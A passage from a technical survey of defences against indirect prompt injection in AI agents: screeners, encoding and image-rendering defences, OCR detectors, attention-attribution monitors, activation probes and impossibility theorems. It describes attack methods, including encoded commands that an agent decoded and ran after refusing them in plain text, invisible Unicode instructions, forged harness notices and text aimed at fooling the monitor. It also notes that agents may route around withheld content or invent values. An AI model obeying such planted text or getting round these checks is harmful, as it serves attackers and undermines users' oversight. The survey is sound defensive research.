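*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) includes this mismatch in a scheme that sorts prompt injections along nine dimensions. One dimension is whether a reviewer can understand an instruction directly once it is exposed, or must first translate, decode or reconstruct it. This depends on the reviewer, since only some people can read a sentence in Finnish. A separate dimension is whether the instruction is visible at all. A base64 string in the middle of a web page is visible but needs decoding,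 while an English sentence in a hidden comment can be read directly once exposed.

Chang and colleagues conclude that a detector or a human reviewer may miss encoded instructions that the agent can decode. They add that encoding does not guarantee success, because a filter can reject a suspicious-looking string without decoding it. They give no attack success rates for encoded instructions. The 40 newly generated attacks they ran against several defences varied other properties.

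They also examined nine benchmarks and found that most consist largely of attacks a reader can understand without decoding. Detection rates from such benchmarks, including the AgentDojo figures for Horizon-Labs and PIGuard, therefore give little indication of how well detectors catch encoded attacks. Chang and colleagues consider this gap easy to fill, since testers can encode existing attacks without changing anything else.

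*The Framing Gap* provides limited direct evidence. One of its ten basic attacks encoded the planted instruction itself in base64, and it failed in all 20 trials on each of three models. On the weakest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the same request in plain words succeeded in 70% of trials. Encoding can therefore make an attack much less effective, at least against an older, small model that takes a single step and cannot run code.

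An agent that can run code is more exposed. Chang and colleagues classify publicly documented attacks, including one from 2024 on Claude's computer-use agent. A user asked the agent to follow setup instructions in a PDF. The agent refused a destructive command in plain text, but decoded and ran it when it appeared in the PDF in encoded form. The encoding got past the agent's own judgement, and no separate screener was involved.

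Running code to decode a string can also give the screener a second chance to inspect it. If the code prints the decoded text, that text comes back as a new tool result, which the harness can screen before the agent acts on it. The harness cannot do this when the model understands the string without a tool, or when a program decodes the text and acts on it in the same run.

### Invisible characters

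Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems, includes characters that take up no space on the screen. According to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, one block of these characters was meant to mark the language of a text and has since become a possible route for prompt injection. A person who checks the page sees an ordinary sentence, but the model also receives the hidden characters.

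Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested whether models act on such text. Each of 30 trivia questions had a visible correct answer and an invisible instruction to give a different one. Five models answered with and without a tool for running Python code, and Graves counted how often they gave only the hidden answer:

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
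| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These averages make the threat look worse than it is for most agents. They include conditions in which the system prompt told the model that hidden characters were present, and in some cases how to decode them. An attacker who controls only a document cannot add these hints to the system prompt. When given no hints, the models followed the hidden text in at most 1.1% of cases without the tool and 11% with it. Graves interprets the high figures as measuring the models' ability to follow hidden text, and the low ones as measuring their tendency to do so unprompted. The tests also put the hidden text in the user's question rather than in a tool result.

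Invisible characters are among the easier problems for a screener, because software can find them by their character codes without interpreting the text. It is harder to decide which to remove. Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character would damage text in some Indian scripts and break up emoji made of several joined characters. Graves recommends filters for the patterns that hidden messages produce.

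*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) proposes comparing the raw input with a cleaned version and raising an alarm if the cleaning removed control or formatting characters. The system should also record what it removed and make invisible characters visible to human reviewers. Keeping both versions guards against an easy mistake, in which the screener classifies the cleaned text but the harness sends the agent the original, so the agent receives a text that the screener never checked.

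### Encoding as a defence

Developers have also used encoding to protect models. They convert all outside text to base64 before the model reads it and leave the user's request in plain text. The model can still decode the outside text but is less likely to obey it, because the encoded block looks nothing like an instruction.

*Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) measured both the benefit and the drawback on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using attacks from BIPIA and tasks from standard language benchmarks. The table's last column is the paper's own method, explained below.

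| GPT-4o | Plain text | Base64 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, emails | 12.0% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Attack success, tables | 36.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Score on academic questions (MMLU) | 79.9 | 64.9 | 75.5 |
| Score on multilingual maths (MGSM) | 53.1 | 5.2 | 52.0 |
| Score on sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 91.7 | 72.8 | 92.1 |

Base64 encoding cut the success rate of attacks on the tables by a factor of about 26, but it also severely hurt the model's performance on mathematics. The loss in performance varied by model and task. GPT-4's score did not fall on the film reviews, but it fell from 83.0 to 44.6 on the academic questions.

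The mixture method sends the model three versions of the prompt, with the outside text in plain form, in base64 and in a simple letter-shifting cipher. If the task is to choose a label, the system adds up the probabilities that the model gives each label in the three runs and picks the highest total:

ŷ = argmaxᵢ (p₁ᵢ + p₂ᵢ + p₃ᵢ)

For free text, a fourth prompt is used to combine the three answers. If an injected instruction works only on the plain version, the other two answers outvote it or the combining step edits it out. The plain version also keeps the mathematics intact. The method takes three or four model calls instead of one.

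The attacks in this study were fixed in advance, so the figures do not measure what an attacker who adapts to the encoding could achieve. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that a model can undo any reversible marking of outside text, so the protection depends on how the model happens to behave.

Models have changed a great deal since GPT-4o, and no one seems to have repeated the base64 experiment on 2026 models. The nearest test, by a different group, uses images instead of base64. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes Pictionary, a defence that turns every tool result into an image of black text on a white background. It relies on the observation that models obey text more readily than the same words in an image. When six models received one instruction as text and a conflicting one as an image, they followed the text 2 to 300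 times as often, although they almost always followed either one when it came alone.

To test the defence, the researchers pooled attacks from two automated methods and from seven human experts who spent 144 hours on the task. They ran every attack on banking tasks from AgentDojo and counted a case as lost if any attack succeeded:

| Model | Tool results as text | Tool results as images |
|---|---|---|
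| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Changing the form of outside text still makes models less likely to obey instructions in it, by a lot for some models and hardly at all for others. The loss in task performance has become smaller and more specific to certain models and tasks. On simulated customer service, three models lost between 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must repair real software, Kimi-K2.6 lost nothing, but GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 10 and 9 points, respectively. One misread character can spoil a code edit but leaves a customer's complaint clear.

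The effect may not last. The researchers attribute it to developers training models to follow instructions mostly with text. When they trained three models on harmless instructions in image form, the success rate of attacks in images rose by 13 to 19 points. Developers who train agents to operate a computer through screenshots could unintentionally weaken the defence in the same way.

A harness that uses either method needs to screen the text before converting it. Otherwise, the screener would receive a base64 string or a picture.

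### Text in images and sound

Pictionary offers no protection when the content is already an image. Much of what agents look at is images, and some web agents work entirely from screenshots. The obvious remedy is optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts the text from an image so that an ordinary detector can check it.

In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,185 hostile images from eight kinds of attack and 948 harmless ones, and compared it with their own detector. SnapGuard combines two signals. It measures how much fine detail varies across the image, because hostile images in their data tended to be unusually smooth. It also runs OCR on the original and on a version with the near-white areas inverted to bring out faint text, then searches the extracted text for phrases that ask for clicks, passwords or a change of task.

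| Method | Harmless images flagged | Hostile images caught |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 9% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge the image | 0% | 55% |
| OCR, then PromptArmor | 0% | 29% |
| OCR, then Prompt Guard | 0% | 7% |
| OCR, then DataSentinel | 1% | 2% |

Du and colleagues attribute the text detectors' poor results to the fact that many of the attacks contain no explicit written instruction. That is true of some attacks. Three of the eight kinds are subtle changes to the pixels of a page or product photo, which add no words for OCR to extract. GPT-4o caught at most 4% of those, compared with 80% or more of each of the other five kinds.

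But missing text does not explain every missed attack. PromptArmor caught 76% and 78% of two kinds of attack that place instructions in ordinary-looking parts of a page, while Prompt Guard caught none. Both received text from the same OCR program, so the instructions must have been in that text in most cases. Prompt Guard failed to recognise them as an attack, and better OCR would not fix that.

Du and colleagues also report that text extraction took about 79 seconds per image with the large OCR model they chose for the text detectors, which would be too slow for most agents. SnapGuard's own OCR program read each image twice in under two seconds. With that program, SnapGuard scored 0.75 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When two much slower vision models, Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o, extracted the text instead, the score rose only to 0.76.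 With a third vision model, LLaVA-1.5, it fell to 0.46.

SnapGuard performed worse than its average on full screenshots, where it flagged 14% of harmless ones. If errors were independent, an agent viewing ten harmless screenshots would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. SnapGuard also caught only 13% of one kind of attack. It uses little compute and did better than the alternatives in the test, but it missed a third of hostile images.

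A planted instruction in a picture is therefore harder to screen than the same words in a text file, though Zhang and Baroian's experiments suggest that the agent is also less likely to follow it. The same is true of audio. A screener needs a transcript, and when the researchers read hostile documents aloud to two models that accept audio, the attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% on one and from 50.5% to 15.8% on the other.

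### Files without a key

A screener cannot read the contents of a properly encrypted file, even with a stronger parser or a higher limit. It can note the file's size and format and, in some archives, the names of the files inside.

However, the agent may be able to get the password from the user's request or the sender's email. A planted instruction in the encrypted file can't affect the agent while the file stays closed. If the agent opens the file with a tool, the screener can check the decrypted text like any other tool result.

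## Can a stronger screener close the gap?

A screener misses part of a tool result when its context window is shorter than the agent's, or when the agent can decode something the screener cannot. Developers have tried to fix this by using a screener as capable as the agent, directing the screener to the passages that matter, and looking for signs of an attack in the agent's internal state.

### A screener as capable as the agent

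A general-purpose language model with a context window as large as the agent's could read the 40,000-token build log without splitting it into segments. It might also understand the encoded string without a separate decoder.

*PromptArmor* (2025) describes a screener built on an off-the-shelf model. Its developers tested four models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to o4-mini, on tool results from AgentDojo. With GPT-4.1 as the screener, no attack succeeded. In a later comparison in *AgentWatcher*, however, PromptArmor lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo only from 22% to 14% or 15%, and on long government reports from 86% to 85%. That comparison used a version of PromptArmor from a separate testing platform, so a different screening model may partly explain the weaker results.

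Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested far longer inputs. They wanted to detect users who ask Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks, which is a different problem from indirect prompt injection. But it also requires finding a short hostile passage in a mass of harmless text. Their long harmless prompts consisted mostly of code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long hostile prompts in a similar way and put the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Three Gemini models judged the prompts:

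| Screener | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 6.7% |

Flash Lite's context window could hold the whole prompt, but the model still missed more than half of the long attacks, so a long window is not enough. Flash did no worse on long prompts than on short ones. It was also the model that Kramár and colleagues wanted to protect, so the screener was exactly as capable as the system it protected. Pro, the largest of the three, missed more attacks than Flash but raised fewer false alarms on harmless questions about security. Extra capability seems to have changed the model's threshold for flagging a prompt more than its ability to tell attacks from harmless prompts.

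Kramár and colleagues note that using a comparable model to check every interaction could double the cost. A language model that screens text also reads any instructions in it, so an attacker can write instructions for the screener as well as the agent.

### Reading the passages behind an action

*AgentWatcher*, a system from Pennsylvania State University, waits until the agent has proposed an action and then asks which text led to it. It works in five steps:

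1. The agent proposes an action, such as a tool call or a final answer.
2. An attribution model, by default the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, processes the user's task, everything the agent has retrieved and the proposed action in a single pass.
3. The software measures how much each retrieved token contributed to the action.
4. It finds the three short stretches with the highest contributions and keeps 150 tokens before and 50 tokens after each.
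5. A monitor model with 4 billion parameters receives these passages, the task, the action and a list of written rules. It explains its reasoning briefly and answers either "no" or "yes". If it answers "yes", it also quotes the suspect instruction.

Step 3 relies on attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token feeds into the processing of a later one. For a retrieved token i and an action a, AgentWatcher averages these weights over all L layers of the attribution model, all H attention heads in each layer and all tokens of the action:

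A(i) = (1 / (L · H · |a|)) · Σ attention from each action token to token i.

The weight on a single token is a noisy signal because language models tend to gather the content of a passage in a few tokens, often punctuation marks. The highest weight may therefore fall on a full stop rather than on the instruction before it. To reduce this noise, AgentWatcher averages A(i) over a sliding window of 10 tokens and keeps the surrounding text. The sliding window also avoids splitting an instruction at a fixed boundary.

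In the build case, the monitor would read at most 3 × 210 = 630 tokens, or 7.9% of the 8,000-token excerpt. A detector that keeps the first 2,048 tokens would read more, but the monitor's 630 are the ones most closely tied to the agent's next action. A negative result therefore applies only to that action. Any planted sentence that has not yet influenced the agent remains unexamined, and the harness has to repeat the check for the next action. The attribution model also needs a context window that fits all the retrieved text. For very long tasks, *AgentWatcher* suggests tracing only the most recent material.

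The monitor has ten general rules and a few extra ones for agents that use tools. One defines an injection as text that gives the agent instructions and diverts it from the user's task. Another exempts instructions that the task requires. A third exempts content from a source that the user named, so if the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, Alice's requests don't count as an attack. Taken literally, that exemption would cover the build log because the user asked the agent to investigate the failed build, even though outsiders wrote part of the log. A developer who adopts these rules should limit the exemption to sources that outsiders cannot write to.

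The main results are below. Ranges cover two kinds of attack. The task score is the share of tasks completed, except for the long documents, where it is each dataset's own quality measure.

| Test | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentWatcher | Task score, no defence | Task score, AgentWatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22% | 0–1% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 24–28% | 1–4% | – | – |
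| WASP (web browsing) | 31% | 2% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LCC (code completion) | 32–50% | 2–3% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GovReport (summaries of government reports) | 86–89% | 0–6% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| HotpotQA (question answering) | 13–34% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The AgentDojo figures come from 200 sampled cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Results were similar with six other agent models, with attacks succeeding at most 1% of the time and task completion falling by one to four percentage points. The evaluation measures outcomes for the whole system, so it does not give the monitor's own false positive and false negative rates.

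One experiment suggests that choosing the passages matters less than the design implies. When the same monitor read the whole context, attack success on AgentDojo stayed at 0–1%, and the results on government reports did not change. The largest difference was in code completion, where one kind of attack succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 3% when the monitor read only selected passages. Most of the protection therefore came from a small language model reasoning with explicit rules. Selection made the model somewhat more accurate and gave it less text to read.

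Even so, one check took 8.2 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. An agent that makes 200 tool calls would wait about 27 minutes if the harness checked each one. *AgentWatcher* recommends checking only before risky actions, such as running shell commands or accessing passwords, and skipping routine ones, such as reading files. If ten of the 200 calls are risky, the wait falls to 82 seconds. But like action review, selective checking can miss harm that involves no risky call, such as a wrong diagnosis of the failed build.

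The developers also attacked their own monitor on the code-completion data. Some attacks added text addressed to the monitor, such as a false claim that the content had already been cleared. Others used a language model to rewrite the attack repeatedly to try to get it past both the agent and the monitor. The first group succeeded in 3–9% of cases and the second in 6–8%, compared with 21–28% and 55–60% without a defence. These are good results, but the attackers were automated and used a few known methods. The attacks with added text were also designed on the assumption that the attribution step would find the planted instruction. An attacker might instead try to keep the instruction out of the passages that step selects.

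The monitor's mistakes on harmless text are harder to fix. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, software and everyday tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its tasks. In one case, the user wanted to buy a set of pencils. The agent came across an email in which Alice asked the user to buy her a light bulb, and gave her account name and password so that she would pay. The monitor flagged the email as an injection. The email was harmless in the benchmark, but the same words from a stranger would be an attack, and more computing power would not help the monitor determine who Alice is.

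### Reading the agent's activations

When a language model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for every token at every layer. These form the model's working representation of the text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Because the agent computes them anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Its input covers every token the agent receives, and it has no separate context window to overflow.

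A probe could also help with encoded text. If the agent understands a base64 string as it reads, its activations may reflect the meaning, which the probe could then detect. Kramár and colleagues cite Youstra and colleagues (2025), who found that probes were a stronger defence than language models against attacks written in cipher.

The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations x by a learned list of weights w and averages the results over all n tokens:

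score = (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ.

Averaging token scores fails on long inputs, as averaging segment scores does, because the harmless text outweighs a short hostile passage. Taking the single highest score avoids this, but one odd token anywhere in the prompt can then raise a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues compromised by having the probe compute a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and report the highest one.

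They trained all but one of the probes below only on short prompts and tested them on the same data as the Gemini screeners:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
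| Attention average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The probe with the plain average missed nearly all of the long attacks, even though it received all of the text. Full coverage therefore doesn't ensure detection if the method of combining the scores loses a short signal. With the ten-token average, the probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, compared with 6.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Training on long prompts worked slightly better still but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

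Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of screener. The combined system lets through prompts with very low probe scores, marks those with very high scores as hostile, and uses Gemini Flash to classify the rest. It made fewer errors than Flash alone, although the error bars overlap, and its running cost was about a fiftieth of Flash's. Google has used the findings in probes that now run in Gemini.

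Length was easier to handle than disguise or gradual buildup. When another model rewrote short attacks as part of a story, the ten-token probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of a conversation.

The work on Gemini concerns harmful requests from users. Several groups have also trained probes for indirect prompt injection, and *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs them on tool outputs across many of its products. Researchers often measure such probes by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked example scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Published probes for agents reach 0.93 to 0.98.

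*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation* gives a reason to doubt these scores. The usual test compares the moment just after an agent has read planted text with other moments in the same run. Those moments also differ in how far the task has progressed and how much text the agent has just read, so a probe can score well by detecting position, length or formatting. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, reached a similar conclusion about agents that operate computers through screenshots. They compared a probe with a single-number baseline and used control images that matched the attacks in irrelevant visual features. After these controls, the near-perfect score no longer showed that the probe recognised hostile content, though part of its signal may still have come from meaning. They studied one model and one benchmark.

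A developer who rents a model from another company usually cannot see its activations, so probes are mainly an option for companies that train models and for users of openly available models. How to respond to an alarm is a separate choice. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses the probe to make the agent reason about the suspicious material before it continues. If the alarm is false, this disrupts the task less than stopping it would.

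### Why no program can always judge text by its meaning

These methods all leave some errors, and theorists have argued that no amount of engineering can remove them entirely. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examine systems that allow or forbid text because of what it means. Their first argument concerns text that describes a computer program:

1. Whether the text is permissible depends on what the program does, and not on how someone wrote it.
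2. Some behaviours are permissible and others are not.
3. The text can describe any program for a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory.
4. By Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, no algorithm can decide for every such program whether its behaviour has a property of this kind.
5. Therefore no screener can sort every text of this type correctly.

A script that runs a calculation and then deletes the user's files shows why Rice's theorem holds. The script is harmful only if the calculation finishes. A screener that judged all such scripts correctly could therefore tell whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

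The third premise does not hold for real computers. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs and memories are finite, so the theorem does not strictly apply. They reply that predicting what a program will do is still very hard in practice, as decades of work on malware detection have shown. That is a fair point about code, but many planted instructions are requests in ordinary language to forward a file or ignore the user, and a screener can recognise those without predicting what a program will do.

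Their second argument does allow for limits on length, but it applies to a model's output. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding a user describes, that the user may know how to reverse it while the screener does not, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden. If some texts are permissible and others are forbidden, one can always pair a group of permissible texts with an equally large group of forbidden ones and treat each permissible text as the code for its partner. Any permissible output might then be an encoded forbidden text, so it must be forbidden too, and the screener has to allow everything or nothing.

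This conclusion carries over poorly to tool results. A harmless sentence in a build log could encode an attack under some scheme, but it can only affect an agent that reads it that way. A stranger who plants text in a log normally shares no secret code with the agent. Glukhov and colleagues say that this proof covers outputs and not inputs.

A later paper, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), shows that if no algorithm can decide a policy exactly, a guard on a model that can produce any text can block every forbidden output only by also blocking infinitely many permissible ones. Undecidability therefore doesn't rule out a screener that never misses an attack, but it does rule out one that also never blocks a permissible output.

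### Why a faster filter can miss a hidden prompt

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, address the case of a weak screener in front of a strong model. Their main theorem rests on four assumptions:

- There are many different harmless prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
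- While the filter is in use, it has no access to the model's architecture or weights. Its developers could only try out prompts on the model beforehand.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a problem its maker can create quickly but anyone else can solve only through a long series of steps. In the one Ball and colleagues use, the solver squares a number r t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The maker chose n as the product of two secret primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

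As a small example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker knows the primes and computes (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the maker gets the same answer by computing only 2⁴ = 16. With large enough primes and a large t, the shortcut is still quick, but the solver's squaring takes a long time. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that extra processors would not speed up the solver's work.

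In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request behind such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, even though it reads every word.

For any source of harmless prompts, the theorem establishes that this attack works on at least one model, but not that it works on every model. The model in the proof has a special procedure for finding and solving hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes become real ones, such as a flaw in Ethereum contracts that an attacker used in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars.

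Two further theorems show that an attacker can defeat any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for a feasible computation. They apply only if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses, and neither is true of a normal agent reading a stranger's web page.

Under its assumptions, the main theorem does not cover a screener with as much computing time as the agent, which could also solve the puzzle. But Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would trust such a screener more than the model it guards. One possible answer is that the screener needs no power to act. If an attack takes it over, it can wrongly approve a text, but it cannot send money or delete files. The theorem also does not cover probes, because they use the model's internals, but that does not prove they would detect a hidden puzzle.

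An agent that can run code might solve a time-lock puzzle without any special procedure inside the model. But someone would first have to tell it to do so, and the screener could see that instruction. The harness could also screen the printed solution, as it can any decoded text.

### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

Both papers show that certain screeners must fail on some input, but not how often that input occurs or how hard it is to produce. A screener could catch 97% of attacks in a test without contradicting any theorem above, just as antivirus software is useful even though no program can recognise all malware. The results do rule out a guarantee, which is a reason to distrust a product that claims one.

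A low average error rate is still only limited reassurance, because attackers do not choose their texts at random. Kramár and colleagues' probe did far worse on rewritten attacks than on ordinary ones. For now, such measurements are a better guide to the risk than the theorems are.

Alice's email points to a limit that more computing power would not remove. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues informally that an attacker can always make a claim that would justify an action if it were true, such as naming a false sender or inventing a company policy. An agent that cannot check the claim must either accept it and sometimes obey an attacker, or reject it and sometimes refuse a legitimate request. A stronger screener faces the same choice, since the missing information is not in the text. The agent could avoid this choice if it had a way to verify the claim, such as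 a signed message or a question to the user, so the paper says that its argument depends on which checks are available to the agent.

### Refusing what the screener cannot decode

A system can refuse any text its screener cannot read, and at least one impossibility result does not rule this out. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence must let some borderline prompt through unchanged if it rewrites unsafe prompts smoothly and leaves every safe prompt as it was. The proof does not cover systems that may reject a prompt.

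Refusal works well against visibly unreadable material, such as an encrypted archive or a string that no decoder can read. It would not stop the hidden prompts in Ball and colleagues' proof, because those look like ordinary text. To exclude them, a system would have to accept only text that someone had approved in advance.

Glukhov and colleagues describe such a system, in which every message must fit one of a small set of templates. An email from a stranger might become "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date]", with the details stored where the model does not read them. The designers can check the consequences of every template before the system runs. Glukhov and colleagues admit that many safe messages would not fit any template. In the extreme case, where a fixed list of requests has fixed answers, a lookup table could replace the language model. A template for build logs might report which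 test failed and on which line, but it would drop an error message that nobody had foreseen.

In the build case, the harness could withhold only the 1,000-token encoded string. The screener would then cover all 7,000 tokens the agent receives, raising coverage of the delivered content from 87.5% to 100% without any improvement in the screener. The string might be a checksum the agent never needed, or it might be the error report that explains why the build failed. The screener cannot distinguish these cases, so withholding the string removes the risk of missing an attack in it but may prevent the agent from finishing the task.

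## What can a system do with content it has not checked?

The screener left two parts of the build log unread. One is the 1,000-token encoded string in the excerpt, and the other is the 32,000 tokens in the middle, which the harness cut out before screening. Withholding the string is one of at least seven possible responses:

| Response | What the agent sees | Unchecked tokens it receives |
|---|---|---|
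| Pass everything silently | The excerpt, with nothing to mark the unread string | 1,000 |
| Pass it with a notice | The excerpt and a note about what the screener did not read | 1,000 |
| Remove the unchecked part | The excerpt without the string, and a note | 0 |
| Withhold the whole result | Only a note | 0 |
| Check the rest on demand | The checked text, then any further passages it asks for | 0 |
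| Extract the needed fields | A few values, such as the failing step and a line number | A few dozen, in a fixed format |
| Ask a person | Nothing until the person answers | 0 or 1,000 |

When a system cannot complete a check, it fails open if it lets the content through and fails closed if it blocks the content. Passing the string on, with or without a notice, is therefore failing open, while removing it or withholding the whole result is failing closed. The last three responses are meant to soften this choice by getting more text checked, letting less of it through, or bringing in someone who knows more.

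### Passing the text on

If the harness passes the excerpt to the agent without a warning, the agent cannot tell the encoded string from the 7,000 tokens that the screener read. If an attacker wrote the string, it reaches the model as if there were no screener. The user loses no work unless an attack succeeds, so nobody has a reason to notice the problem. A developer can also introduce this behaviour accidentally by using a screener that outputs only yes or no.

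Cutting the middle out of a tool result without marking the cut can ruin the task even when there is no attacker. If the harness joins the first 4,000 tokens directly to the last 4,000, a line about downloading a package may appear just above an error from a test that ran twenty minutes later, and the agent may attribute the error to the package.

A system can pass the text to the agent with a notice that marks the unchecked part. An attacker's string still reaches the model, so the protection depends on how the model reacts. The model may leave the string encoded, or decode it because the task seems to require it. Notices also become less effective if most results carry one, as they would for an agent that reads long logs all day.

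### What an omission notice should state

A useful notice tells the agent what is missing, how much, why, and how to get it checked. For the middle of the build log, it might read:

> The harness left out lines 411 to 3,702 of this log (32,000 of 40,000 tokens) because the output was too long. The screener has not examined them. You can see part of them by calling `read_log` with a range of lines, which the screener will check first.

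The position of the missing lines helps the agent judge whether they are likely to contain the cause of the failure. The amount missing shows whether reading all of it is realistic. The reason it is missing affects the next step, because an agent can read overlong text in pieces, but a string the screener cannot decode will fail the same check again.

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests between applications and models. When an attachment is too large for Google's Model Armor to scan, LiteLLM's error message includes the attachment's size and the scan limit in bytes, but no instructions for getting the file checked.

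The notice must come from the harness, because anyone who can write to the log can forge one. A forged notice might claim that the screener had approved the rest of the file, or send the agent to an outside address for the missing lines. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested planted text that posed as trustworthy metadata. On AgentDojo's office-chat tasks, with PromptArmor as the screener, standard attacks succeeded 8% of the time. Adding the disguised attacks raised the total to 72%.

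A harness can make its notices harder to forge by putting them in a separate field that tools cannot write to, and by removing imitations from the tool's text. The separation is imperfect because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens.

A notice that some content was not checked is weak evidence about what that content contains. Suppose one log in 1,000 is hostile. If hostile and harmless logs are equally likely to exceed the screener's length limit, a notice that a log was too long leaves the chance of an attack at one in 1,000. If 80% of hostile logs exceed the limit but only 40% of harmless ones do, the chance rises to about one in 500. An agent that treats every notice as a sign of an attack will therefore abandon a lot of harmless work. It would also be a mistake to treat the lines around the gap as safe because the notice doesn't cover them, since the screener may have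 missed something there.

### Removing the unread part or the whole result

If the harness removes only the encoded string, the agent can still diagnose most failures from the other 7,000 tokens. But an attacker who controls part of the log may be able to make the harness delete useful information, for example by producing so much output that the harness cuts the real error message. The agent then gives a wrong diagnosis even though it has read only checked text.

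If a system withheld the whole result whenever it contained a string that no decoder could read, an attacker could block the agent's access to the entire log by planting one such string. Harmless strings such as checksums and identifiers, which are common in build logs, could have the same effect. The agent would see only the notice and could not explain the failure.

An agent in this position may guess. It might read that a build stopped with an error, infer that a package is missing, and edit the list of dependencies. The edit looks like ordinary work, so an action reviewer that never sees tool results has little reason to question it. Yu and colleagues guard against such guesses in their method for extracting data from tool results by instructing the model to take every value from the result and to write "None" for anything it cannot find. They do not measure how often models invent values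 without that instruction.

The agent may also try to get the text another way. It could run the build again, open the saved log with a shell command, or fetch a copy from the build server. An agent can do this without bad intent, and developers sometimes encourage it. In AgentDojo tests by Yu and colleagues, the agent's standing instructions include trying a different query if a tool reports that no results are available. That is sensible advice for a search, but it could lead an agent to work around a refusal. Withholding therefore works only if the harness screens every route to the same content or blocks the routes it cannot screen. The agent has less reason to look for other routes if the notice names a permitted one.

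### Checking the rest in pieces

With checking on demand, the agent starts with the 7,000 readable tokens and a notice, and the screener examines each further passage the agent requests. The harness still has to decide what to do if a passage fails the check, but the decision affects a few hundred lines instead of the whole log.

An attacker can reach the agent only through passages the agent opens, and must get past the screener there. The attacker might do this by splitting an instruction across several passages that look harmless separately. To catch this, the harness can rescreen earlier passages together with each new one, as long as they fit in the screener's context window.

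The task can fail because the agent doesn't know where to look. The decisive line may contain the word "killed" or only a number, so a search for "error" would miss it. Repeated reads also take time and leave the encoded string unread.

### Extracting only what the task needs

Yu and colleagues start from the observation that tools often return much more than the agent needs. An agent looking for an email address may receive a phone number, a postal address and free-text comments with it, and the comments give an attacker the most room. Their *ParseData* module, which they call tool result parsing, works in four steps:

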